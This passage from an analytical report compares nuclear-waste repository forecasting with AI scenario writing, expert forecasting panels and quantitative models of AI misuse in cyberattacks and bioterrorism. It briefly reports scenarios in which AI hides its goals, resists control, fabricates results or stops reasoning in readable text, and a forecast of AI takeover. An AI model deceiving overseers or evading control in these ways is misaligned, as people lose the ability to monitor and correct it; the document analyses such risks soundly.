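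Such records are expensive to keep, and a very detailed one can be hard for an outsider to follow. The Madrid report recommends layering the documents, with a short, clear account at the top and the technical details underneath. A reader who knew about the carbon dioxide projects in Texas would then only have to find the line giving the DOE's reason to see that it was wrong.

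## Scenarios of advanced AI compared with the repository method

People who write scenarios of advanced AI usually look a few years ahead instead of 10,000, so they can check their scenarios against what happens. Otherwise they face much the same choices as Sandia's panel did about whom to ask, how much detail to give, and whether to assign probabilities.

### A month-by-month story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems might overtake people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research, and each model helps build the next. Chinese spies steal one of the models in February 2027. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

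The five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Sandia's committee chose its experts from a list of nominees, but the five authors were not selected that way, and four of them had already worked on AI safety or AI policy. The commenters may have added some variety of views, but the authors decided which comments to accept.

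*AI 2027* describes a single future in such detail that it is unlikely to happen exactly as written. In a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working out even if each is unlikely. WIPP's Boston team said that its probabilities did not cover the names and dates in its stories. Kokotajlo and colleagues, by contrast, aimed for predictive accuracy, so readers have to take their dates seriously, and the conjunction effect becomes more of a danger. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* treats it both as a forecast and as fiction meant to persuade.

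Writing forward one period at a time can also make a story move too fast. Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each with a 0.6 probability of taking one month and a 0.4 probability of taking six. If the writer always picks the more likely outcome, the story lasts ten months. But the chance that all ten steps are quick is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and the most likely total is 30 months, with four slow steps. AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been its writers' most likely single year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

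FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, thought superhuman AI programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected, partly because AI companies might put commercial success first. This disagreement is on record, but the story follows only the faster timeline.

The text also states that its plot depends on the assumption that, by about April 2027, the models stop reasoning in words people can read. If they keep reasoning in mostly faithful English, the authors wrote, bad behaviour will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic. This gives outsiders a specific change to watch for.

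### The timelines model and its critics

Kokotajlo and colleagues published a model to support their dates. It starts from the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. It had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. In the model, Kokotajlo's team gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would be quicker than the last.

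This possibility drew the most detailed criticism, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), which a physicist published under a pseudonym. A simplified calculation shows the problem. In March 2025 the best models could handle tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 per cent reliability. Getting from there to tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours, requires 13 doublings. At a steady four months each, that takes 52 months, until mid-2029. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it takes

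4 × (1 − 0.9¹³) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 30 months

which ends in September 2027. On this assumption, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it starts. If the models had been able to handle only 15-second tasks in 2025, the steady trend would have reached a working year 24 months later, but the accelerating one only about 5 months later. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on what AI could do at the time.

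Replying to comments on a forum posting of *AI 2027*, a team member said that the forecast gave some probability to both shapes, and that new measurements already lay above the steady trend. He also said that the team had formed its views and mostly finished the story before METR published its graph. This answers the charge that the team fitted the story to one graph, but it also means that the dates did not come from the published model. For much the same reason, the Southwest team's calculated figures for WIPP were a weak check on its intuitive ones.

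Publishing the model let outsiders find mistakes. In July 2025 the authors moved their median date for superhuman coding back by a year and a half. In December they replaced a graph because they had generated the original curve wrongly.

Other elaborate models have turned out to depend on one poor estimate. A reader's comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

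The team has since revised its dates in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knew which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and their dates hardly changed.

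The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR's findings reached the public in a report that 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, summarises. From October 2025, Anthropic's combined score on a set of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI itself. That implies a pace of

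1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the historical rate due to AI alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of the 2027 story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given such a pace a probability of under 4 per cent. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

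Anyone can repeat the multiplication, but the inputs are harder to check. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tests are, METR's 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put the result between about 1.1 and 2.5. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version omits the evidence for this. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions from other forecasters. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, while many others were sceptical.

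### Scenario sets for governments

Officials usually want several futures to test a policy against, and the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) provides five. The office developed the method in 2023, when it worked with over 70 experts on a first set of scenarios, which it published in 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. It chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, and defined two extremes for each, giving 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. In 2026 the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the scenarios.

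These are closer to generic futures. "Slow Burn", for example, represents many histories in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, although the text adds a few specific events, such as a market correction in 2028. The procedure resembles the Washington B team's, with a vote at the end to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

The office gave no likelihoods, and it left out UK government action so that officials could test their own policies. The five scenarios also leave gaps. AI outperforms experts at almost everything only in "Take-Off", where it also hides its goals and resists control, so officials can't use the set to see how a policy would work if AI were just as capable but stayed under control. The office acknowledged that very capable AI might also coexist with low adoption, but none of the five scenarios combines the two.

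Users can also reintroduce weights implicitly. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its planning, it assumed advanced AI and used only the three faster scenarios. This may be sensible, but it gives the two slower ones no weight.

The office named its outside reviewers and noted that the text did not necessarily reflect their views. Readers can see who commented but not who disagreed with what. To repeat the original selection, an outsider would need the reason for discarding each of the 19 combinations and the votes on the other 13.

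In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) focused on the pace of AI progress. In their four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, extended past trends and took comments from nine national delegations. They gave no probabilities and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four. For each scenario, they scored AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including creativity and the physical handling of objects. Researchers can measure the same abilities in 2030 to see which scenario came closest, which is harder to do with purely narrative scenarios.

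Other organisations have chosen different factors. The think tank CFG arranged its scenarios by the speed of progress and by how few organisations control the most advanced systems. *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), a World Economic Forum paper, uses AI progress and how well prepared workers are. Many of its contributors were companies' strategy officers, who may be less able to describe what losing a job will be like than what employers will do.

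### Role-playing exercises

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams make decisions as governments and AI companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game over four years. Players often ended up in destabilising races. They reached international agreements in many games but found them hard to keep, and unexpected crises could change the course of events.

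RAND's "Day After" exercises use a fixed crisis. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an early version about attacks on computer networks. Players deal with a crisis set some years ahead, then with a worse stage of it, and then return to the present to discuss what they should do now to prepare. RAND used the format for advanced AI in *Infinite Potential* (2025). The players were senior American officials facing a large cyberattack of unclear origin, and their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state or an AI that nobody controlled.

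Neither exercise assigns probabilities to futures. Organisers of such games usually choose players for their jobs, or because a host invited them, rather than for balance across disciplines. This suits the games' purpose, which is to find out what officials would overlook under pressure. WIPP's scenario writers could not recruit players this way, because the officials in question would live thousands of years in the future.

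A race recurred in many of the 43 games, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because one group designed the rules and a game about competition encourages players to compete. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also relied on the facilitators' observations. A log of each team's decisions and reasons would help an outsider check their conclusions, and the outsider could then rerun the game under rules that made cooperation easier.

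### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to Sandia's use of experts, because it asks for probabilities and keeps the reasons. Its tournament on existential risk ran from June to October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. There were 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They made forecasts alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, for dates from 2024 to 2100. The institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. (It later ran a separate study of biological risk.)

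The experts and superforecasters argued for months but came no closer to agreeing about AI. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Reporting the groups separately showed a disagreement that an average would have hidden. The choice of experts may explain part of that disagreement, because about 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI.

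In 2025 the institute started a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which more than 300 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations make new forecasts every month for three years. For one question, they are given scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and forecast what share of the panel will then choose each as the closest match to the world. On average the experts expected 23 per cent to choose the rapid scenario. The question neatly gives a generic future a number that somebody can check later, although the answer will rest on the panel's opinion. Most of the panel's questions concern 2027 or later, so for now the project is more useful for following how the experts' views change than for measuring their accuracy.

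A panel can answer only the questions its organisers ask. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another survey, run by the AI Digest, as a way to track something like the worldview of the 2027 story, in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities. Forecasters could do well on such a survey and still miss a danger that this worldview leaves out.

### How the forecasts have done so far

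In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2027 story's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the story's. Overall, progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Weighting every number equally gave a higher average of 75 per cent, because 7 of the 15 numbers concerned computing power, which was closer to schedule. The story's takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

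Nine months later, METR's findings brought the team back to 2027. Someone who had relaxed in February because the story was running late would have had to think again by November. Frequent scoring corrects forecasts, but a score based on less than a year of events can change quickly. The method also assumes that history is following the story's path at a different speed, and some of the later claims suggest that it has partly taken another path:

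| Claim in the story | Events |
|---|---|
| Late 2025: rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leading company | The leading American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| Early 2026: AI makes algorithms improve 50 per cent faster | METR's figures for autumn 2026 imply overall progress about 70 per cent faster at Anthropic |
| Mid-2026: China begins merging its AI research under state control | In June 2026 the Government Office for Science described a policy of self-reliance and cheap open-source exports |
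| 2026: the leading company earns 35 billion dollars | By spring, OpenAI was earning at a rate of over 25 billion dollars a year |
| Late 2026: the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI had slowed, but with little firm evidence that AI was the cause |

The story did well on the technology and on revenue, and less well on the relations between companies and on China. Its authors estimated that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so a 50 per cent gain there would speed up overall progress by only 25 per cent. The 70 per cent at Anthropic is well above that. The revenue figure comes from *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, which grades an earlier essay on AI. That essay had sketched revenue at a rate of about 100 billion dollars a year, so the earnings that roughly support the story's forecast count against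 the essay's.

Forecasters may be generous when they grade their own predictions. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each claim its own page, with the evidence on both sides, one of six ratings from "confirmed" to "not yet testable", and what would change that rating. Its author uses AI agents to gather evidence every week and approves each change personally.

The tournament's participants underestimated AI. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. As Hobbs and colleagues note, AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to the institute's own review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. A common way to score such answers is the Brier score,

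B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while someone who had said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

A single surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times. But across this question and three about standard AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. The forecasts underestimated progress on all four questions. These errors were not independent, because one period of fast progress would affect them all, but anyone using the tournament's longer forecasts should allow for AI moving faster than most of its participants expected. The review found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and views on extinction,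 so these scores do not show which extinction estimate, 3 or 0.38 per cent, is more accurate.

### Attaching signs and decisions to a scenario

The Government Office for Science asks officials how they would know they were moving towards one of its futures and what they would have to measure, but leaves the answers to them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to make a forecast specific enough to track in this way. It takes Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", defines it precisely, describes what should happen along the way if it is right, and gives it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

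Suppose that a government is considering an inspection team with access to AI companies' internal systems, in case "Take-Off" begins early. The team would take nine months to recruit and train. If companies might hand most of their research over to AI by December 2027, the government has to decide by March. It could then attach dates and decisions to the scenario like this:

| Date | Early sign | Decision if the sign appears |
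|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | AI alone at least doubles the pace of progress at a leading company | Recruit the inspection team |
| June 2027 | A leading model no longer reasons in readable text | Require companies to monitor it in a way that does not rely on reading its reasoning |
| October 2027 | A company lets AI choose and run most of its experiments | Inspect before the company trains its next model |
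| December 2027 | None of these has happened | Move the scenario's dates back and choose new signs |

Take the first row, with numbers invented for illustration. The government starts with a 30 per cent chance that the scenario is coming. It thinks that the sign would appear with a probability of 0.7 if so, and 0.2 if not. If the sign appears, the chance rises to

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.6

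and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. Suppose that the team costs 50 million pounds and would prevent a loss of 200 million if the scenario came true. It is then worth having above a probability of 25 per cent. Waiting until February makes sense, because the sign can change the decision and there is still time to recruit. If the loss were 5 billion pounds, the threshold would be 1 per cent and the government should start recruiting now, since neither result could bring the chance that low. Early signs are therefore most useful for expensive measures, while cheap protection against a very large loss shouldn't wait for them.

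The government also has to record in advance how to measure each sign. METR's estimate could vary from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, which is enough to determine whether the first sign has appeared. The DOE and the EPA had the same problem with borehole plugs, where the answer depended on how they drew the boundary. The record should specify the tests, the starting date, who does the calculation, and what happens if a company refuses to supply data.

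Some of the most important claims have no useful early sign. In the 2027 story, one model fabricates results less often as its training continues, and the safety team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. A sign that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change the probability of either. Monthly scoring can show whether AI is becoming more capable on schedule, but not whether it has hidden goals.

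### How quickly present practice goes out of date

The EPA's rule for WIPP assumes that people will go on drilling as they do now. A rule for AI could likewise assume that future systems will have the abilities of present ones. Either assumption avoids the need to agree on a forecast, but the one about AI would fail much sooner. WIPP's official drilling rate took 27 years to triple. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of programming task that AI can complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase that amounts to tripling about every five months.

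The OECD scenarios have already aged in this way. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their slowest scenario AI stays at roughly the level of that time until 2030. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from the same month. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the paper described. In the scenario where progress continues, AI can do many month-long professional tasks by 2030. A month of work is about 160 hours, less than four doublings from 12 hours. If the recent rate of about three months per doubling continues, AI would be able to do month-long programming tasks in early 2027, at least if even odds of success are enough.

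Extrapolating the trend is only slightly better than assuming the present level will hold, because the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about three. A five-year review cycle like WIPP's would be far too slow, because even at seven months per doubling, the task length would grow about 380-fold between reviews.

The assumed borehole at Yucca Mountain is a better precedent for AI than the drilling rate at WIPP because it did not depend on a forecast of drilling. A regulator could require a company to show that its safeguards would hold against an AI system that can work unsupervised for a month, before any such system exists. The regulator would not need to know when such a system will arrive, but it would have to raise the assumed ability before real systems reached it.

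## Expert estimates of harm from the misuse of AI

A regulator can assume that an AI system is able to work unsupervised for a month, but can't estimate the expected harm from that assumption alone. Somebody still has to want to misuse the system, get access to it, do whatever the AI can't do, and get past the defences. A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route, with what means and against which defences. Analysts who attach numbers to a threat model are trying to quantify what criminals might do, as Hora and von Winterfeldt tried to do for drillers.

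### How the numbers fit together

Analysts begin by naming an actor, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal group that extorts money from small companies. They divide the attack into steps that all have to succeed, and then estimate

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Each estimate has two versions. The baseline describes attackers who have no useful AI, and comes from crime statistics and expert opinion. The second assumes that the attackers have an AI system of a stated ability. Specialists call the increase from the first to the second "uplift".

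Suppose that there are 200 groups, that each makes 50 attempts a year, and that a successful attack does 100,000 dollars of damage. An attack has five steps, and an attacker who reaches a step has a 0.5 chance of passing it. The chance of passing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so the expected harm is about 31 million dollars a year. If AI improves the odds at every step by 20 per cent, to 0.6, overall success is multiplied by

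1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

and the harm rises to about 78 million. If AI also raises the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage by 20 per cent each, the total is 1.2⁸, or 4.3 times the baseline, although no single figure has changed much.

This multiplication is correct only if each 0.5 is the chance of passing a step among attackers who have passed all the earlier ones. An expert might easily give the average for all attackers instead, and the two differ because someone who is good at one step tends to be good at the others. Suppose that half the attackers are skilled and pass any step with a probability of 0.8, while the other half manage only 0.2. The average at each step is still 0.5, but the overall chance of success is

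(0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.164

which is five times the earlier figure. The effect of AI now depends on whom it helps. If it raises only the unskilled attackers, from 0.2 to 0.4, the average at every step goes up by the same 20 per cent, yet overall success goes up by only 3 per cent, because the unskilled still nearly always fail somewhere. If it raises only the skilled ones, from 0.8 to 1, overall success triples.

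Steps are also linked when one cause affects several of them. A defender who notices the second step will be watching for the third, and an attacker who relies on one AI account at every step loses all that help at once if the company closes the account.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattacks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, has built nine models of this kind for cyberattacks. Its account of the work, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, names WASH-1400, a 1975 American study of reactor accidents, as the precedent. Critics attacked that study's probabilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such faults. WIPP's Futures Panel took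 its procedure from a later reactor study, so both efforts draw on reactor risk assessment.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents the nine models. The team combined types of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with types of target and attack. It favoured combinations that had been common and dropped those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to change with AI. The remaining nine include phishing by hobbyists, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by a leading state.

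Preferring attacks with a historical record makes the baseline easier to estimate, but it excludes attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. If nobody currently attempts a type of attack, its baseline is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that new types of attack would need another approach.

The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to connect AI ability to the figures in the models. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws in software. Experts estimated how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step against a given target if the attacker had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. An earlier pilot study (2025) had tried this with one benchmark and one figure.

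Human experts did this for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each figure, the specialists gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, their confidence in that range, and their reasons. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them individually. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten figures at five levels of AI ability, though the team skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. The exercise took eight weeks and cost 10,000 dollars.

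For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts. One human specialist then checked all the answers for implausible ones.

The human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their figures can be compared. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. Because these quantities are multiplied together, an estimator who is 70 per cent too low on two of them produces a result that is too low by a factor of eleven (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). In the finished model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. Barrett and colleagues recognise that the published totals for the other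 eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 already increased expected harm in nearly all scenarios, most of all in phishing by hobbyists. Systems able to complete both benchmarks would increase it further. No single quantity accounted for the increase across the nine models. In the ransomware scenario, the step at which attackers most often fail changed as AI improved, which helps defenders decide where to spend money.

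In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell instead when attackers had the AI of 2025. The language model's output attributed this to the tools getting in a skilled attacker's way, which is possible. But part of the fall comes from the model's ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so gave less weight to rare, expensive attacks. Suppose that nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI doubles the cost of a typical attack, but forgets the rare expensive one, will report $2 million, which looks like a two-thirds reduction. The language model also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could do harder tasks, although that AI could do all the easier ones too.

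The human experts' uncertainty grew with the AI's ability, as one would expect, since they had seen today's systems but had to imagine later ones. Barrett and colleagues call all the results illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions. They have not yet compared the models with real incidents. The models also assume that defences stay as they are and that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. The second assumption is easy to relax. If only half the attackers get access, and access multiplies their success by 2.5, the total rises by a factor of 1.75. It is much harder to allow for defenders who improve their own tools.

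### From a virology test to an epidemic

Experts have far fewer past cases of biological misuse to work from. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) concluded that the scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI in this field. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for thirteen hypothetical levels of AI ability.

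The experts' median estimate started at 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the median was 1.25 per cent, but it fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. Protecting the models included keeping them proprietary, so the 0.4 per cent estimate doesn't cover a model that anyone can download and alter.

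Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, checked in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. This undermines the 0.3 per cent as well as the dates. For any one person, the baseline has to be an average over the worlds with and without the capability:

0.3 = p × 1.5 + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the chance that AI has the capability by the date in the question, early 2026, and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20 per cent. Group medians needn't combine in exactly this way, but the low baseline evidently depended on the capability being unlikely. Once AI had it, the experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5 per cent unless safeguards were in place.

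A later survey makes that reading doubtful. The non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast among 77 forecasters and specialists was that 12 per cent would complete the three main tasks with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. If the groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded with the internet alone and four with AI. A trial this small can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but the forecast of 27 per cent would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group.

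The experts in one study underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, while those in the other overestimated how useful AI would be in a laboratory. Both can be true because passing a test about experiments is different from helping a beginner carry one out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models performed at or above expert level on biology tasks done at a computer, but inferring harm from such scores is the weakest step in the estimate.

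The 77 respondents put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.3 per cent before they learned the trial's result, and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Experts in the earlier study had put the risk at 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists, which it had already done by the time of the later survey. Experts may react less to a test result than they predict they will, although the two studies surveyed different people, and some of the later respondents may have been counting on the safeguards that companies had put on their models.

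Parry and colleagues also asked respondents about a future trial in which AI makes novices five times as successful. The median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, a factor of about 2.3. If a fraction s of the risk depends on novices' skill, a fivefold improvement multiplies the total by 1 + 4s. The respondents therefore answered as if about a third of the risk came from novices, and the rest from trained scientists, accidents and other causes that this kind of help would not affect.

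### How these studies compare with the WIPP panel

Sandia's panel was selected from seventy volunteers, but SaferAI's nine were simply those who accepted, which its authors call a convenience sample. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited widely, but some of its specialists had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and people who go to these are probably more worried than other biologists. The five invented experts are much less independent than any of these groups. If n estimators make errors with a correlation of c, their average is only as good as that of

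n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. For five characters and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1. Nobody has measured the correlation, but the characters did disagree less than the human experts, and a second round of estimates hardly changed the quality of their answers.

The AI studies state their conditions more fully than WIPP's interviewers did. SaferAI's questions specify the attacker, the attack step, the target and the AI's ability, which leaves less room for an unstated condition like the one behind the Washington A team's figures of 7 and 70 per cent. Experts can still overlook information they are given, and one gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of the printed baseline. In the biological study, AI that matches virologists by early 2026 would suggest fast progress in general, so an expert may raise the estimate to 1.5 per cent partly because of other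 abilities the AI would also have. In that case, the increase would not measure the effect of this one ability alone.

SaferAI also handles disagreement well. Its computer picks one expert at a time and draws every figure in the calculation from that person's answers, so the spread of results includes the differences between experts. This also avoids the small averaging error in the Southwest team's total. A median shows much less of the disagreement. In the survey of 77 people, the median was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the respondents were at or below 0.005 per cent and a quarter at or above 1 per cent, a 200-fold gap. The range narrowed after they had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Some of the narrowing must be due to learning, but some may be due to respondents moving towards the group's view, as in the Southwest team's provisional figures.

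It is easiest to trace an estimate to a reason when the question is narrow. SaferAI collected a reason for each estimate, from both people and the language model. But the model's reason, that tools could get in an attacker's way, did not account for the whole fall in the espionage figure, so readers can't assume that a stated reason explains the number. In the biological study, experts went directly from a test result to an estimate of epidemic risk, so the medians can't show which step they thought AI would make easier.

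Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, filled that gap with a model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. It uses six quantities: the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom others would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. Righetti also asked six specialists and five superforecasters for their own values. Righetti estimated that an AI that helps with both laboratory work and planning would raise the annual risk from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, while the reviewers' median was a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the higher figure was 0.15 to 13 per cent, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI.

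A commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that splitting the question helps, and argued that experts would do better if someone described the AI system and asked them for the total damage. They would then allow for things the model leaves out, such as more criminals taking up a profitable kind of attack, or companies spending more on defence once losses mount. If experts agree about every step and still disagree about the total, the commenter added, the organisers' model fails to capture the source of the disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts found narrow questions easier, that broad ones leave each person imagining a different scenario, and that only the split version shows where the risk comes from. Both arguments have merit, and the practical answer is to ask for the total as well, which is how WIPP's interviewers caught Washington A's missing condition. SaferAI would like to do this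 but has not had the time or money.

### Capability thresholds

Most AI companies have avoided these calculations by using capability thresholds, stated levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The thresholds are stylised scenarios, like the borehole at Yucca Mountain. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forum post, compares the 2025 wording of the two best-known sets. OpenAI's "High" level and Anthropic's "CBRN-3" (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) both describe AI that substantially helps novices make or obtain dangerous weapons. OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "CBRN-4" describe AI that helps experts develop new kinds of threat.

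*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* quotes OpenAI's definition of "High", which refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is sensible because, if a company compared each model with the one before, ten successive improvements of 10 per cent would multiply the help by 2.6 without any of them looking meaningful.

"Meaningful" is still open to interpretation, and SaferAI objects that a company can reinterpret such a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. In biology, a company that relied on the computer-based tests would conclude that AI helps novices a great deal, while one that relied on Active Site's trial could say that nobody has detected any help. A threshold needs to name the test that decides whether it has been met, and preferably the size of the effect required.

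SaferAI also objects that a threshold describes what a model can do, not how much harm would follow, so it can't be used to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. Righetti tried to convert one threshold into expected harm. It is met if, in a controlled trial, AI enables another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel judges the AI's help with planning satisfactory. Righetti estimated that this would lead to an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year and valued them at about 100 billion dollars, or roughly 8 million dollars per life. That total is the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework. The average combines many years with no attack and a rare year with an enormous death toll.

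### The scenarios in the EU's code

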